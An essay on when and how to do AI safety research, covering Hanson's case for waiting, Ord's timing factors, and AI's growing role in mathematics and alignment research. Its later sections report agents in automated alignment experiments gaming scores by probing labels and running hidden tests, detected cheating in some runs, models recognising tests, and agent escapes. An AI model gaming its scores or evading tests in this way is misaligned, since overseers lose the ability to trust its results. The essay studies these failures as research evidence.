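An invented example shows how timing and form combine. Suppose a project on current models is worth 10 if AI keeps the features the project depends on until it becomes transformative, and 1 if it does not. A more general project is worth 4 either way. If those features have a 10% chance of changing each year, the value of the project on current models is

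transformative AI in 4 years: 0.9⁴ = 0.66, so 0.66 × 10 + 0.34 × 1 = 6.9

transformative AI in 24 years: 0.9²⁴ = 0.08, so 0.08 × 10 + 0.92 × 1 = 1.7

The first case matches the date DeepMind considers plausible, and the second roughly matches the expert panel's median date for AGI. The project on current models is better if transformative AI arrives within about ten years, and the general project is better if it arrives later. Distant threats are harder to see clearly. The philosopher Toby Ord calls this nearsightedness, and the economist Robin Hanson uses it as an argument for waiting.

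If the yearly chance of change is 3% instead of 10%, the project on current models is worth 5.3 even after 24 years, and it is the better choice in both cases. Nobody has a good estimate of this yearly chance. Forecasting organisations could start to produce one by asking what form future AI will take as carefully as they ask when it will arrive. For example, they could ask whether the leading models at the end of 2028 will still do most of their reasoning in readable language, or whether they will keep learning after release. Safety researchers could then see which of their projects depend on the answers.

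## Should a problem be worked on now or left until more is known?

Nobody can foresee in much detail what form advanced AI will take, so it may be better to leave some safety problems until the systems exist. Robin Hanson has argued for this since the late 2000s, when he and Yudkowsky debated it on the blog they shared.

### Hanson's case for waiting

Hanson accepts that AI will one day deserve a good deal of safety work. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019), he argues for putting most of it off because people will know more about the problem later and resources saved now will have grown by then. *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?* (Hanson, 2022) adds that people have usually learned to control a system by seeing in detail how it does its job. If an AI system that scheduled a taxi firm's cars stopped sending them to waiting passengers, the firm would soon notice and replace it. If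 an AI system that ran a whole company stopped answering to the investors, they could respond as they already do to human managers who behave that way.

Hanson thinks people can do very little without such experience. *AI Risk Again* (Hanson, 2023) points out that someone in the year 1500 could hardly have worked out how to control twentieth-century organisations or weapons. In the interview, he made the same point about building a research field. He argued that it would have been absurd to train scholars in nuclear conflict in the year 1000, because a field is worth building only shortly before people need it. He also feared that the public would learn to ignore warnings if it heard them for decades before there was an acute problem.

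The benefit of saving depends on how long the wait is. At a return of 3% a year after inflation, $1 million grows to

after 10 years: $1 million × 1.03¹⁰ = $1.3 million

after 100 years: $1 million × 1.03¹⁰⁰ = $19 million

In 2019 Hanson thought human-level AI was probably at least a century away, so saving looked very attractive to him. For someone who expects human-level AI in ten years, the gain from saving is only about a third.

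Hanson makes an exception for what he and Yudkowsky call "foom", in which one small project's AI suddenly becomes more powerful than the rest of the world put together. People could influence such a system only before the jump, and they would have to start early because they could not predict when it would come. If the jump is equally likely in every year and comes after two centuries on average, the chance of it next year is 0.5%, which Hanson considers high enough to act on. But if AI needs two centuries of small improvements, give or take 10%, there is almost no chance of it arriving next year.

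Robin Hanson thinks small improvements are much more likely than a sudden advance, because most innovation has worked that way. The speed and efficiency of the best locomotives rose fairly smoothly from about 1800, and in every academic field the most cited papers receive only a small share of all citations. *Thoughts on Robin Hanson's AI Impacts interview* (Byrnes, 2019) replies that citations follow the same pattern in mathematics, where Grigori Perelman suddenly announced a proof of the Poincaré conjecture in 2002 after a century of failed attempts. Citation counts therefore cannot rule out a sudden advance by one project.

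Hanson's case also assumes that warning signs will come in time. He expects the shift to an economy dominated by AI to take roughly a decade, which he considers long enough for ordinary testing to reveal alignment problems. Until then, he wants a few people to follow the subject and warn everyone else when trouble is near.

### Reasons for urgency without a sudden jump

Hanson wrote in 2017 that, as far as he could tell, foom was still the main reason for society to worry about AI. In response, *Some disjunctive reasons for urgency on AI risk* (Wei Dai, 2019) lists four other reasons, any one of which would be enough.

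- Property rights may not protect people from AI systems that are far more capable than they are, even if many such systems develop around the world at once.
- Aligned AI may cost much more to design and run. If the first human-level systems are not aligned, aligned ones may never catch up.
- AI systems may gain control of the economy slowly by their own standards but quickly by human ones. People would then have little time to solve alignment before human values counted for very little.
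- By the time everyone can see that alignment is hard, superintelligent systems may be close. They could change what people believe and want through propaganda or clever philosophical arguments, and a person might need an equally capable, aligned AI for protection.

The first reason is mostly about how bad the outcome could be, and Hanson could accept it and still prefer to wait. The other three are also about time, since each describes a case where the warning comes too late to act on.

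In the discussion, Hanson replied that solving a problem depends mostly on the total resources devoted to it, not on how many years the work takes. If society can move a lot of money and people to alignment after a warning, waiting still makes sense even if AI then changes quickly. Wei Dai thought this was poor advice for the people it was addressed to. A researcher who does something else today does not create extra alignment researchers for the future. A funder can save money, but there will be plenty of money once the danger is clear, and funders already had trouble turning money into qualified researchers. Wei Dai also thought that the safest approaches to alignment might depend on philosophical problems that take a century to solve, so starting after a clear ten-year warning would be hopeless. Hanson doubted that solving those problems would help much.

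Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, described how gradual progress could still end badly. In his scenario, advanced AI takes N years to build but N + 5 years to make safe. Accidents get worse each year. People propose remedies, but they either fail or make the AI less useful, so developers keep experimenting with the powerful designs. Engineers who can study a misbehaving system may still not learn how to fix it.

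Byrnes also argued that people who wait lose the chance to make some decisions. Research done now influences which kind of advanced AI people will eventually build, and some kinds may be much harder to control. It is fairly easy to abandon a dangerous design that is decades from working, but once somebody has published working code, the whole world would have to agree not to run it.

In *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* (Shapira, 2023), Liron Shapira objected to the comparison with 1500. He agreed that control is complicated and that people know little about it in advance, but he argued that nobody in 1500 was a decade or two away from something far more intelligent than themselves that might kill everyone if they failed to control it. Hanson answered that Shapira was assuming foom. He argued that a superintelligent system could outwit its owners only if they had missed its growth while it was still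 weak. Another reader replied that developers might well miss it, because they had no good measure of dangerous abilities and nothing that automatically stopped a training run when they appeared.

### Hanson's position in 2026

So far, Hanson's picture of the AI industry has been more accurate than his dates. Several companies sell models of similar ability, and none is far ahead. Warning signs have appeared before any catastrophe, and funding has followed. Coefficient Giving's commitments to AI safety will have grown about sixfold in two years if its 2026 forecast is right. Researchers have also learned things from real systems that they could hardly have worked out beforehand, such as that narrow training can cause emergent misalignment.

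In 2019 Hanson wrote that AGI was not "remotely close". He called it crazy and extreme to predict a 15% chance that human labour would be obsolete within ten years and a 35% chance within twenty. Neither period has ended, so the disagreement isn't settled. But the median expert in this year's panel expects AGI around 2050, and in February 2026 an article in *Nature* argued that the best existing systems should already count as AGI. Hanson prefers to measure progress by AI's share of the economy. AI still has a long way to go by that measure, since the combined yearly revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the end of 2025 was less than a thousandth of the world's output.

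Hanson's comparison with 1500 no longer fits most practical safety work, because the systems now exist. In 2023 he noted that chatbots were very unlike the AI that people feared, which would improve itself, act on its own plans and hide its intentions. He said he would rather wait until people could see concrete, serious problems before working harder on control. The escapes of AI agents this summer were such a problem, so by his rule people should work on containing agents now. Problems that no existing system shows, such as how to trust a successor much more intelligent than its designers, should still wait under his rule. Many foundational researchers want to start with those problems.

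Hanson's assumption about warnings has held up less well. Tests have revealed problems, as he expected, but the newest models often recognise tests, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra with known faults. Later warnings could also come too close together to be useful. In the interview *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (Wiblin, 2026), Ord considers what would happen if AI sped up AI research so much that five years of progress took one. People learned to use cars and guns safely through manageable accidents with weaker versions, and such a jump could skip the accidents that would otherwise lead to regulation. Ord thinks an explosive acceleration is unlikely but credible. The economist Roger Myerson also starts from how little anyone knows, but reaches the opposite conclusion to Hanson. In *An Economic Perspective on the Potential Challenges of Artificial Intelligence*, Myerson (2026)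 argues that because AI may change the world in ways people cannot comprehend, they must study its effects before it is too late to prevent the harm.

### Ord's five factors

Hanson mostly asks whether to work on AI safety now or later. In a 2014 analysis for the Global Priorities Project, a research group, Ord asked which kinds of work to do first. Of the five factors he discussed, one favours delay and four favour an early start.

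**Nearsightedness** is a reason to wait. Ord imagines a woman who spends ten years making self-improving AI safer. She may later learn that another risk was more serious, that a different part of the AI problem mattered more, that ordinary AI researchers would have done the work anyway, or that she should have worked on policy. She was not foolish, but she would have depended less on luck if she had waited.

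**Course setting** means finding out whether people are working on the right things and redirecting them if they are not. For example, a movement might be training specialists in one risk when it needs people with more general skills, and it will waste less effort if it changes course early.

**Self-improvement** covers education, better management, political influence and anything else that makes later work more productive without much upkeep. A person who plans to take a degree should usually take it early, to have more years to use it. For an organisation, the most valuable improvement may be reducing its risk of collapse.

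**Growth** increases how much work people can do later. Money in the stock market might buy twice as much labour after two or three decades. Ord thought recruitment could do far better, and that an hour spent early on building a movement might produce a hundred hours later. He warned that a movement that grows too fast can lose its values or fall apart, and that growth slows once the people who are easiest to interest have joined.

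**Serial depth** is the number of stages that people must finish one after another. For example, builders cannot start the tenth storey of a skyscraper before the ninth. If a research problem has many such stages, starting late may leave too little time to solve it, however many people join.

Ord concluded that over the following decade people should put more effort into course setting, self-improvement and growth, and leave more of the research on specific risks for later. People can build up money, influence and supporters without foreseeing which problems will matter, because they can use them for whatever does. He relied on a survey of 174 experts whose median date for roughly human-level AI was 2040, or 2050 among the leading researchers. Since that left 25 to 35 years, he thought it quite plausible that research on specific risks was worth less than a tenth of what it would be worth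 later, and that work on growth or course setting was worth ten times as much. These were guesses, and he hoped that somebody would build quantitative models.

### Serial depth and foundational research

Three of the four factors that favour an early start are reasons to recruit, train, raise money or plan. Ord allowed for some early research on specific problems, but mainly because it could show which risks were real, give the subject academic respectability or attract supporters. Only the fourth factor, serial depth, makes the research itself urgent, so it is the strongest argument for starting early on foundational problems, whose solutions may depend on a long series of earlier results.

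Suppose that for any project

years needed = years that nobody can shorten + shareable work in person-years ÷ number of people

A set of tests for AI models might need 200 person-years of work that people can share, plus one year that nobody can shorten. A theory of how an agent can trust its successors might need fewer person-years of shared work, about 60, but 15 years that nobody can shorten.

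| Number of people | Tests | Theory |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 11 years | 18 years |
| 100 | 3 years | 15.6 years |
| 1,000 | 1.2 years | 15.1 years |

If a clear warning came ten years before transformative AI, a funder who had followed Hanson's advice could still get the tests done by hiring 23 people, but could not get the theory finished in time, however much it spent.

Ord was less certain of serial depth than of any other factor. The business examples he knew involved delays of a couple of years at most, and he could not say how early research would have to begin, or whether the benefit would outweigh the risk of working on the wrong problem. Readers who discussed Wei Dai's list also disagreed about this. One compared alignment to inventing general relativity, and said fifty Einsteins would not have done that fifty times as fast. Another answered that some problems, such as public-key encryption,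 need only a single breakthrough that a small team can make, so each extra team adds another chance of success. Perelman's proof built on ideas that Richard Hamilton had developed in the 1980s, so one stage of that research took about two decades. But this is a single case, and nobody knew during those decades how many steps remained.

A long chain of results is also especially vulnerable to nearsightedness. If a theory has five stages and each has an 80% chance of still being relevant when researchers finish it, the chance that all five will be is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. An error in the first stage could undermine everything built on it.

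The argument supports an early start more than a large budget. In the example, raising the number of theorists from 20 to 100 saves less than two and a half years. At $250,000 a person, 20 theorists cost $5 million a year, about half a percent of what Coefficient Giving expects to commit in 2026. Hanson wanted a few people to keep track of the problem, so a small group of theorists would be close to his proposal. If nobody knew which line of research was right, more groups would be worth funding because they could start from different assumptions. By last year's rough count, agent foundations organisations had only eight people, too few for many separate attempts.

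### How Ord's advice turned out

Ord's advice to build up people and influence looks good in hindsight. In *Broad Timelines*, a March 2026 essay for the research group Forethought, he recalls meeting Allan Dafoe about ten years earlier and not knowing what Dafoe meant by "AI governance". The field now has hundreds of practitioners, and governments want their help. Ord also co-founded Giving What We Can in 2009 to encourage people to donate much of their income, and more than 10,000 have joined. Ord chose both examples himself, and he does not list attempts at growth that failed.

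According to *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a Forethought research note by William MacAskill and Mia Taylor, the effective altruism community has grown by roughly 10 to 25% a year. At those rates it would become 2.6 to 9.3 times as large in a decade. These figures don't show how much of the growth came from deliberate recruitment, which someone would need to know to check Ord's guess about the value of an early hour.

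The evidence for Ord's guess that specific research was worth less than a tenth as much as later work is mixed. Christiano and colleagues published their method for learning from human feedback early in the decade that Ord wanted to devote mainly to other things. If they had waited until chatbots were common, developers would have had to train those chatbots some other way. MIRI's theoretical work from the same period has had no comparable use, although its supporters expect it to matter for systems that do not exist yet.

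People also misjudged which early safety research would become irrelevant. The Future of Life Institute's *Optimizing AI Safety Research*, an interview with Owen Cotton-Barratt from about 2017, warned that researchers might spend years making neural networks safe and transparent, only for AGI to use an entirely different design. Neural networks have remained the basis of the most capable AI, so that research became more relevant, and postponing it because of this warning would have been a mistake.

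In 2026 a moderator of the EA Forum drew attention to Ord's analysis again and asked whether people had divided their resources well. One reader thought there was still too little talent and influence for the largest problems, and that people had repeatedly taken energy and money away from good ways to grow. But the movement could not have grown by recruitment alone, because new members needed something to work on.

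Ord's median date for transformative AI is now 2038, close to the 2040 he used in his plan. He took the earlier figure from the 2014 survey, which asked about a different milestone. About half the time he expected to have has passed, so by his reasoning a larger share of the work should now go to specific problems.

### Planning for both early and late AI

Ord's median date for transformative AI is 2038, with an 80% range of 3 to 100 years, but he thinks a single date is a poor basis for a plan. He defines transformative AI as AI that could take over the world if it were misaligned and that doubles the pace of scientific and technological progress. In the discussion of *Broad Timelines* on the EA Forum, a reader complained that nobody could measure such a threshold. Ord answered that he wanted to forecast the deadline for alignment. If he forecast something more measurable, such as when AI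 could do 99% of remote jobs, people would have to guess how that date related to the deadline.

The wide range of possible dates for transformative AI does not justify picking whichever date one likes. Ord compares a government that plans only for late AI to a mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as usual because it probably won't. Waiting until the date is clear would not work, because the uncertainty will probably last until transformative AI is almost here, when only hasty and crude responses will be possible.

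After publishing *The Precipice* in 2020, Ord thought there was no time to write another book that would matter. He now thinks he overestimated the problem. A book needs about five years to be planned, written, published and read widely enough to have an effect. He gives transformative AI about a one-in-five chance of arriving within five years, so

value kept by a five-year book: 1 − 0.2 = 0.8, or 80%

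The same sum works for a ten-year research programme that is useful only when it is complete. Ord's essay gives no probability for ten years, but it should lie between his 20% for five years and his 50% for 2038, twelve years away. If it is 40%, then

value kept by a ten-year programme: 1 − 0.4 = 0.6, or 60%

In ten years, however, a researcher could instead finish five projects of two years each, and the early ones would be much less likely to come too late. Suppose that the chance of transformative AI is 5% by the end of the second year, 15% by the fourth, 24% by the sixth, 32% by the eighth and 40% by the tenth. The five short projects are then worth

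0.95 + 0.85 + 0.76 + 0.68 + 0.60 = 3.84

times as much as one short project that is certain to finish in time. The long programme has to be 3.84 ÷ 0.6 = 6.4 times as valuable as a short project to do equally well, compared with 5 times if transformative AI could not interrupt either. This is a fairly small penalty, and a real prerequisite could easily be worth more than six small results.

The book calculation leaves out nearsightedness, the main factor in Ord's earlier analysis. If a programme also has a 10% chance each year of becoming irrelevant because AI changes, a ten-year programme keeps 0.6 × 0.9¹⁰ = 0.21 of its value, and a five-year one keeps 0.8 × 0.9⁵ = 0.47. With a 3% yearly chance, the ten-year programme would keep 0.44 and the five-year one 0.69. Long programmes should therefore study questions that will matter for many kinds of AI. Foundational researchers say that their questions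 will, but they have to show this for each one.

Ord thinks that if someone's best option takes five to ten years to produce results, it will still be their best option about half the time after they account for the possibility that AI arrives early. He told Wiblin that a five-year project might lose as much as half its value, but that this hardly matters if the project would otherwise do ten or a hundred times as much good as the alternative.

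### Should most people still plan for early AI?

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, wrote the leading reply to Ord on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers publish. He agrees with the main idea of broad timelines but thinks most people should focus on short ones. He gives about a 25% chance that AI will fully automate AI research and development within two and a half years, and 50% within five. On those odds, a book that takes five years to write would keep only half its expected value if it had to come out before that milestone.

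His probabilities make slow work less attractive, but they do not rule it out. If the chance rises to 70% after ten years, a figure that he does not give, the long programme has to be about 8.5 times as valuable as a two-year project instead of 6.4. Greenblatt's case depends more on his other reasons:

- Fewer people are working on the problems now than will be later.
- Plans for the near future are easier to aim, because less will have changed, and people think about it more concretely.
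- He thinks early AI would be more dangerous, and that work usually does more good when the danger is greater.
- Work designed for early AI usually remains useful if AI comes late, while work designed for late AI is less useful if it comes early.

One reader questioned the claim that focusing on short timelines does little harm if AI comes late. Companies such as Anthropic have used the possibility of early AI to justify building it themselves, which may bring the danger closer.

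Ord agrees that safety and governance work is more neglected now than it will be later. He counts this as an extra advantage of doing direct work today, and thinks that in some cases it matters more than the risk of finishing too late. A simple calculation supports him. If a field grows by 10 to 25% a year and returns are logarithmic, one person's work in five years' time adds between 62% and 33% as much as it would now. Waiting therefore loses 38 to 67% of the work's value, well above the 20% that his book loses. This loss also weakens his 2014 argument for postponing specific research, which paid little attention to how crowded the field would become.

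However, neglectedness can also favour slow projects, since few people will work on them if most safety researchers expect AI within a few years and choose their work accordingly. Ord suspects that the safety community is already betting on early AI rather than just hedging against it. Another reader of his essay disagreed, saying that people do too much work on alignment and too little on delaying AI, and that most research on other problems ignores how anyone would solve them in time.

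*Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* compares worlds in which AI fully automates AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. MacAskill and Taylor agree with Greenblatt that experienced people who can start at once probably do the most to prevent an AI takeover by planning for an early date. They think 2035 is a better target for funders. New organisations take time to start and new researchers take time to train, so it would be hard to spend tens of billions of dollars usefully by 2027. They suggest that people who want to improve the world that follows, for example by preventing a few people from seizing power, should perhaps plan for 2045, because an AI takeover is less likely to make their work pointless if automation comes later.

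MacAskill and Taylor also point out that preventing a takeover is worth more if the world would otherwise go well. By their estimates, a future without a takeover is about 30 to 50% more valuable if the automation comes in 2035 than if it comes in 2027. Leaving aside how likely each date is, planning for 2027 is then better only if it would reduce the risk by at least 30 to 50% more than planning for 2035 would. They put little trust in these figures and say they might have ranked 2027 first on another day.

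The right plan also depends on what a person can do. *Timelines to what?*, a 2026 essay about weighting dates by how much a person could achieve, compares starting safety work now with taking a master's degree first. It argues that starting now is usually better, even if that means you "show up to the fire immediately with a less powerful hose", but does not say everyone should skip the degree. Ord likewise wants people to specialise, with somebody preparing for each plausible date rather than everyone preparing for all of them. A researcher who can test next year's models should probably do that. One of the few people who can make progress on a long theoretical problem has a good reason to start now, because people who join after a warning may not be able to make up the lost years.

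## If AI can do research, which problems should people still work on?

The argument for starting early on long theoretical problems assumes that people will have to solve them. Until recently, people did all the research, but funders can now buy it by the hour from AI systems too. A problem's tractability therefore also depends on how much of the work AI can do and whether anyone can tell its good work from its bad.

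### What AI has done in mathematics

Much of agent foundations and learning theory is mathematics, so AI's mathematical record is some of the best evidence of what it could do for foundational problems. In May 2026, *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (2026) reported that a Google DeepMind system had attempted 353 open problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős and solved nine of them without help. Two had been open for 56 years. The computing cost was a few hundred dollars per problem. If every attempt cost $300, whether or not it succeeded, then

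cost per solved problem = 353 × $300 ÷ 9 = about $11,800

That is roughly the cost of two and a half weeks of a researcher's time at $250,000 a year.

Some of the problems that AI solved early were more neglected than hard. *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) describes running Aletheia, another DeepMind system, on 700 of Erdős's problems. Aletheia solved four open questions by itself, but most of the open problems it solved were quite elementary. One supposedly open problem was nearly identical to a question in a 2012 exam for Chinese school students.

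Neglect does not explain the results from later in the year. In the summer, OpenAI announced solutions to ten problems, each at a cost it put at less than $2,000. Nobody had made progress on the main result for any of these problems in at least a decade. Willison (2026) noted that the company did not say how many other problems it had spent that much on without success. In November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used the company's AI, Claude, to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The AI researchers surveyed in 2023 had not expected AI to solve a problem of this kind until about 2050.

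According to *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026), Alpöge guided Claude for months, whereas most of the 377 results that OpenAI released in October came from a single prompt. Written versions of Alpöge's proof ran to more than 250,000 pages. He released it instead as 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step.

AI still fails on many problems. *The Gold Rush in AI4Math* (2026), a survey of papers in which AI did a substantial part of the work, lists 717 named open problems, of which 103 remain open and 93 are only partly solved. The true failure rate is probably higher, because people rarely write papers about failed attempts.

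### Three stages of a foundational problem

Solving a foundational problem requires finding the right question, stating it precisely and proving the answer. Bernhard Riemann found and stated his question in 1859, so Alpöge and Claude only had to find the proof.

The checks on their proof depended on experts having already written the Riemann Hypothesis in Lean and vetted the wording. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes how volunteers confirmed the result within a day. Dozens of people compiled Alpöge's code, two independent programs confirmed that it proved exactly the vetted statement, and several proof checkers tested the reasoning. Nobody had to understand the proof to know that it was correct, because everyone agreed on what it was supposed to prove.

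Many safety problems have no such formal statement. In his slides *Conceptual Research on AI Safety*, Vincent Conitzer, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, asks whether "agents" are even a good way to think about AI in the abstract, and if so, what the word means. A proof checker cannot answer these questions.

Mathematicians do not yet know how to test whether AI can help with this earlier work. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested four AI systems on ten research problems with unpublished solutions. For seven, at least one system produced a proof that expert referees accepted, sometimes after small corrections. Abouzaid and colleagues say that finding good conjectures and definitions is at least as important as proving things, but that they have no concrete proposal for measuring AI's ability to do it. AI may therefore be better or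 much worse at this work than people assume.

How much AI speeds up a foundational problem depends on how much of the work is proving. Suppose AI makes proving 100 times as fast and does not help with anything else. If proving is a share s of the original work, then

speed-up = 1 ÷ (1 − s + s ÷ 100)

| Share of the work that is proving | Overall speed-up |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 times |
| 50% | 2.0 times |
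| 90% | 9.2 times |

Fast proofs can also help people state a problem precisely. A theorist who proposes a definition of trust between an agent and its successor could ask an AI system what follows from it. If the system proves that the definition allows obviously dangerous successors, the theorist can discard the definition after a day instead of a year. Mathematicians who worked with proof-searching agents found the agents good at catching formal statements that did not mean what people had intended. Such checks could shorten some of the research stages that people have to finish in sequence, which would weaken the main argument for starting on theory early.

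### One problem from question to proof

Many models can fit the same training examples. Resolution, the alignment organisation that received Coefficient Giving's largest safety grant, studies which of these models developers will get and how it will behave outside those examples. This question illustrates all three stages.

One attempt to make this precise is singular learning theory, which studies how a model's error changes as its parameters change. Consider two tiny models, each with two parameters, a and b, that can take any value between −1 and 1:

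error of model 1 = a² + b²

error of model 2 = a² × b²

Model 1 is perfect only if both parameters are zero, while model 2 is perfect if either one is. If someone picks the parameters at random, the error is below 0.0001 about 0.008% of the time for model 1 and 5.6% of the time for model 2, or roughly 700 times as often. A learner that weighs every setting by how well it fits the data favours solutions with many nearly perfect settings around them.

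The theory describes the size of this region with a number λ, called the learning coefficient. Leaving out a factor that changes slowly,

share of settings with error below ε ≈ constant × ε^λ

λ is 1 for model 1 and ½ for model 2. For a learner that follows the rules of probability exactly, the average error on new examples of the same kind is roughly λ divided by the number of training examples. So the vague question of which of the two models developers will get is partly a question about λ.

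In a real network, the perfect settings can form a far more complicated shape. Resolution of singularities, a theorem Heisuke Hironaka proved in 1964, lets mathematicians change the coordinates until each small piece of the shape looks as simple as model 2's. They can then work out λ.

Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 478* that Resolution used AI to translate this theorem and its proof into Lean. A researcher and several AI agents first wrote a 112-page plan that closely followed the existing literature. Another agent then directed the work, which took about a week, cost an estimated $135,000 and produced about 600,000 lines of code. Resolution has already used the result to extend parts of singular learning theory and hopes eventually to shape how models learn.

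This result is useful, but the agents were following a proof known for six decades, so it doesn't show that AI can answer an open question about alignment. The mathematics also leaves part of the original question unanswered, because it describes learning that weighs every possible setting of a network, while developers train networks by making many small adjustments. And λ predicts average error on familiar kinds of examples, while the safety worry is mostly about unfamiliar ones. Somebody still has to judge whether these gaps matter, and perhaps find a better statement to prove.

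In agent foundations, even more of the remaining work is deciding what to prove. For example, before anyone can ask an AI system to prove that an agent may trust its successor, someone has to decide what such trust should require when the agent reasons with probabilities.

### The case for handing the research to AI

Many people nevertheless expect AI to do most alignment research, perhaps including the theory. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, set out a version of this plan before criticising it:

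1. Developers build AI agents that can run alignment experiments, and confirm that the agents are not secretly pursuing goals of their own.
2. People and agents together collect evidence that the next generation of agents is safe, and each generation does more of this work than the last.
3. Developers hand over the main responsibility for research once agents are better than people at every relevant task.

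If handing research over to AI works, a theory that would take people decades might take AI months. A human theorist who starts now would add little, while someone who makes AI's research more trustworthy would improve everything it later produces. People have to do that work before the handover. Someone who believes that foundational problems are prerequisites can accept this plan, because those problems would still have to be solved, but by AI instead of people.

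*Riemann is Good News For Alignment* (Snider, 2026) adds that AI has become superhuman at some research before it can act independently in the wider world. Snider calls this order lucky for safety. It gives people a chance to use the research before they face the more dangerous systems, though the same abilities will probably also speed up the development of those systems.

Experiments on automated alignment research are encouraging so far. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave nine Claude agents the weak-to-strong problem, training a stronger model on a weaker one's labels. They measured success as

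gap recovered = (student's score − teacher's score) ÷ (best score − teacher's score)

where the best score is what the student achieves when it learns from correct labels. Two of the researchers spent seven days adjusting existing methods and reached 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, for about $18,000. If the teacher scored 60% and the best score were 80%, the researchers' student would score about 65% and the agents' student about 79%.

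A later experiment covered more of the faults that developers worry about. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, 2026) had Claude agents look for training methods to reduce ten faults, such as deception, flattery and revealing private information. For each fault, the agents tried methods on a small model and received scores on three to five benchmarks. For all ten faults, the leading method also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The improvements persisted when the researchers tested selected methods on larger models.

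Chen and colleagues also collected ideas for seven of the faults from 28 people with an average of two and a half years in AI safety. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, and an agent cost about $4 an hour to run, while the people were paid $150 an hour. But each person had at most eight hours and could not revise an idea after seeing its results. The agents' result was also the best of about 150 attempts, so it overstates how good their method is.

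These problems suited AI because the researchers could score the answers automatically. Wen and colleagues think the main bottleneck is becoming the design of good tests, rather than having ideas and testing them. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, methods that the agents developed against a single benchmark did not generalize, so the choice of benchmarks mattered a great deal.

The two experiments seem to give conflicting evidence on whether people should guide the agents. Wen and colleagues' agents did much better when each started with a different research direction, because otherwise they soon converged on a few similar ideas. Chen and colleagues started each run with one specific human idea and found no improvement. Perhaps agents need help to spread out their search but not to choose individual methods. If so, an experienced researcher's hunch about what will work is becoming less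 valuable.

### How plausible errors could get through

Bowkis and colleagues think this plan could convince developers that a dangerous system is safe, even if no agent is trying to deceive them. They distinguish "crisp" tasks, such as proving a stated theorem, from "fuzzy" tasks, which have no clear standard of success. The most worrying fuzzy tasks are those where human judgement is consistently wrong in some way. If people reward the answers that look right to them, the agents will learn to repeat those mistakes.

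Judging whether an advanced AI is aligned includes at least two tasks of this kind. Researchers cannot put the system in a position to cause a catastrophe and watch what it does, so they have to measure something else, such as honesty in a test, and decide how much the result reveals about what the system would do in that position. They also have to combine many pieces of evidence that may share a flaw.

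Suppose three tests each have a 10% chance of missing a dangerous model. If their errors are independent, then

chance that all three miss it = 0.1³ = 0.001, or 0.1%

Now suppose that half of each test's 10% comes from one shared assumption, such as that the model cannot tell it is in a test. When the assumption is false, all three tests fail together, so the chance is

0.05 + 0.95 × (0.05 ÷ 0.95)³ = about 0.05, or 5%

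That is 50 times the first figure, although no single test has become worse. AI could make this problem harder to notice, because it can produce far more studies than people can read, and agents built from the same model may miss the same errors.

Bowkis and colleagues also expect AI's errors to be harder to catch than people's. Training rewards work that human reviewers approve of, so the mistakes that remain will tend to be ones that reviewers miss. Mathematics already provides some evidence for this. Referees for *First Proof Second Batch* often found that AI systems explained the routine parts of a proof in great detail and glossed over the hardest step. When Feng and colleagues trained their system to search the web, it mostly stopped inventing papers, but it still cited real papers for results they did not contain. A reader can spot an invented paper in a minute, but it may take an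 expert to notice that a real paper does not contain the cited result.

Lean can catch such errors in a proof because the proof has to lead to an exact statement. Alignment experiments often have to rely on a score instead, and agents can raise the score without solving the problem. Wen and colleagues' agents could submit as many answers as they liked, so some changed a single answer and worked out the correct label from whether the score rose. On programming questions, some ran the programs to see which worked, when they were supposed to learn from the weak teacher. None of the researchers had predicted these tricks.

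Chen and colleagues used stricter checks and found cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 agent runs. They excluded those runs. The figure covers only detected cheating. It is a reasonably good sign for problems with clear tests and hidden data, but it is weak evidence about problems that have neither.

The high scores may also not carry over to the systems that companies sell. Wen and colleagues applied one of their agents' best ideas to a production Anthropic model and gained only half a point, which could have been chance. They suspected that they had used the idea badly. This is one of the few failures that a team working on automated alignment has described publicly, and Wen and colleagues note that researchers typically publish only their successes. Resolution's success with Hironaka's theorem therefore doesn't show how often AI fails at alignment theory.

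In most sciences, other people find errors when they build on the work. A 940-page human attempt at the Riemann hypothesis was posted on the same day as Alpöge's proof. Readers using AI reported problems in it within hours, and nobody was harmed. But if a company releases a dangerous system because of a mistaken safety assessment, there may be no chance to correct the mistake.

This is a strong argument against relying on AI's safety assessments as they are, but it doesn't show that people should do all the research themselves. Human researchers make systematic errors too, and they may not finish in time. Geoffrey Irving, who helped write the critique, is not a pessimist about alignment. In an August debate recorded in gustaf's *Transcript* (2026), he indicated strong disagreement with Yudkowsky's claim that aligning superintelligence is beyond the reach of current human institutions.

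Bowkis and colleagues suggest two ways forward. Researchers could train agents on tasks people can check, and learn to predict when the skill will carry over to tasks people can't check. Or they could help people judge harder work, for example by dividing it into smaller questions or by having AI systems debate it. Existing versions of these methods do not solve the problem of combining pieces of evidence that share flaws.

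### Will AI be good enough at philosophy?

Beyond errors in safety research, Wei Dai worries that AI may become very good at coding, mathematics and science while its judgement about values and long-term strategy lags behind. It could then help people build powerful technologies faster than anyone can work out which to use and for what. In June 2026, Forethought interviewed him about whether such a dangerous lag is inevitable, and whether people need to solve "metaphilosophy" before they can trust AI with questions about the long-run future.

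Metaphilosophy is the study of what philosophical questions are and how anyone makes progress on them. Wei Dai turned to it after working on decision theory, which he found very hard to finish. He argues that people understand how science makes progress much better than how philosophy does, and that the two appear to use different methods, so training that makes AI good at science may not make it good at philosophy. Companies also have stronger financial reasons to automate science and technology than philosophy.

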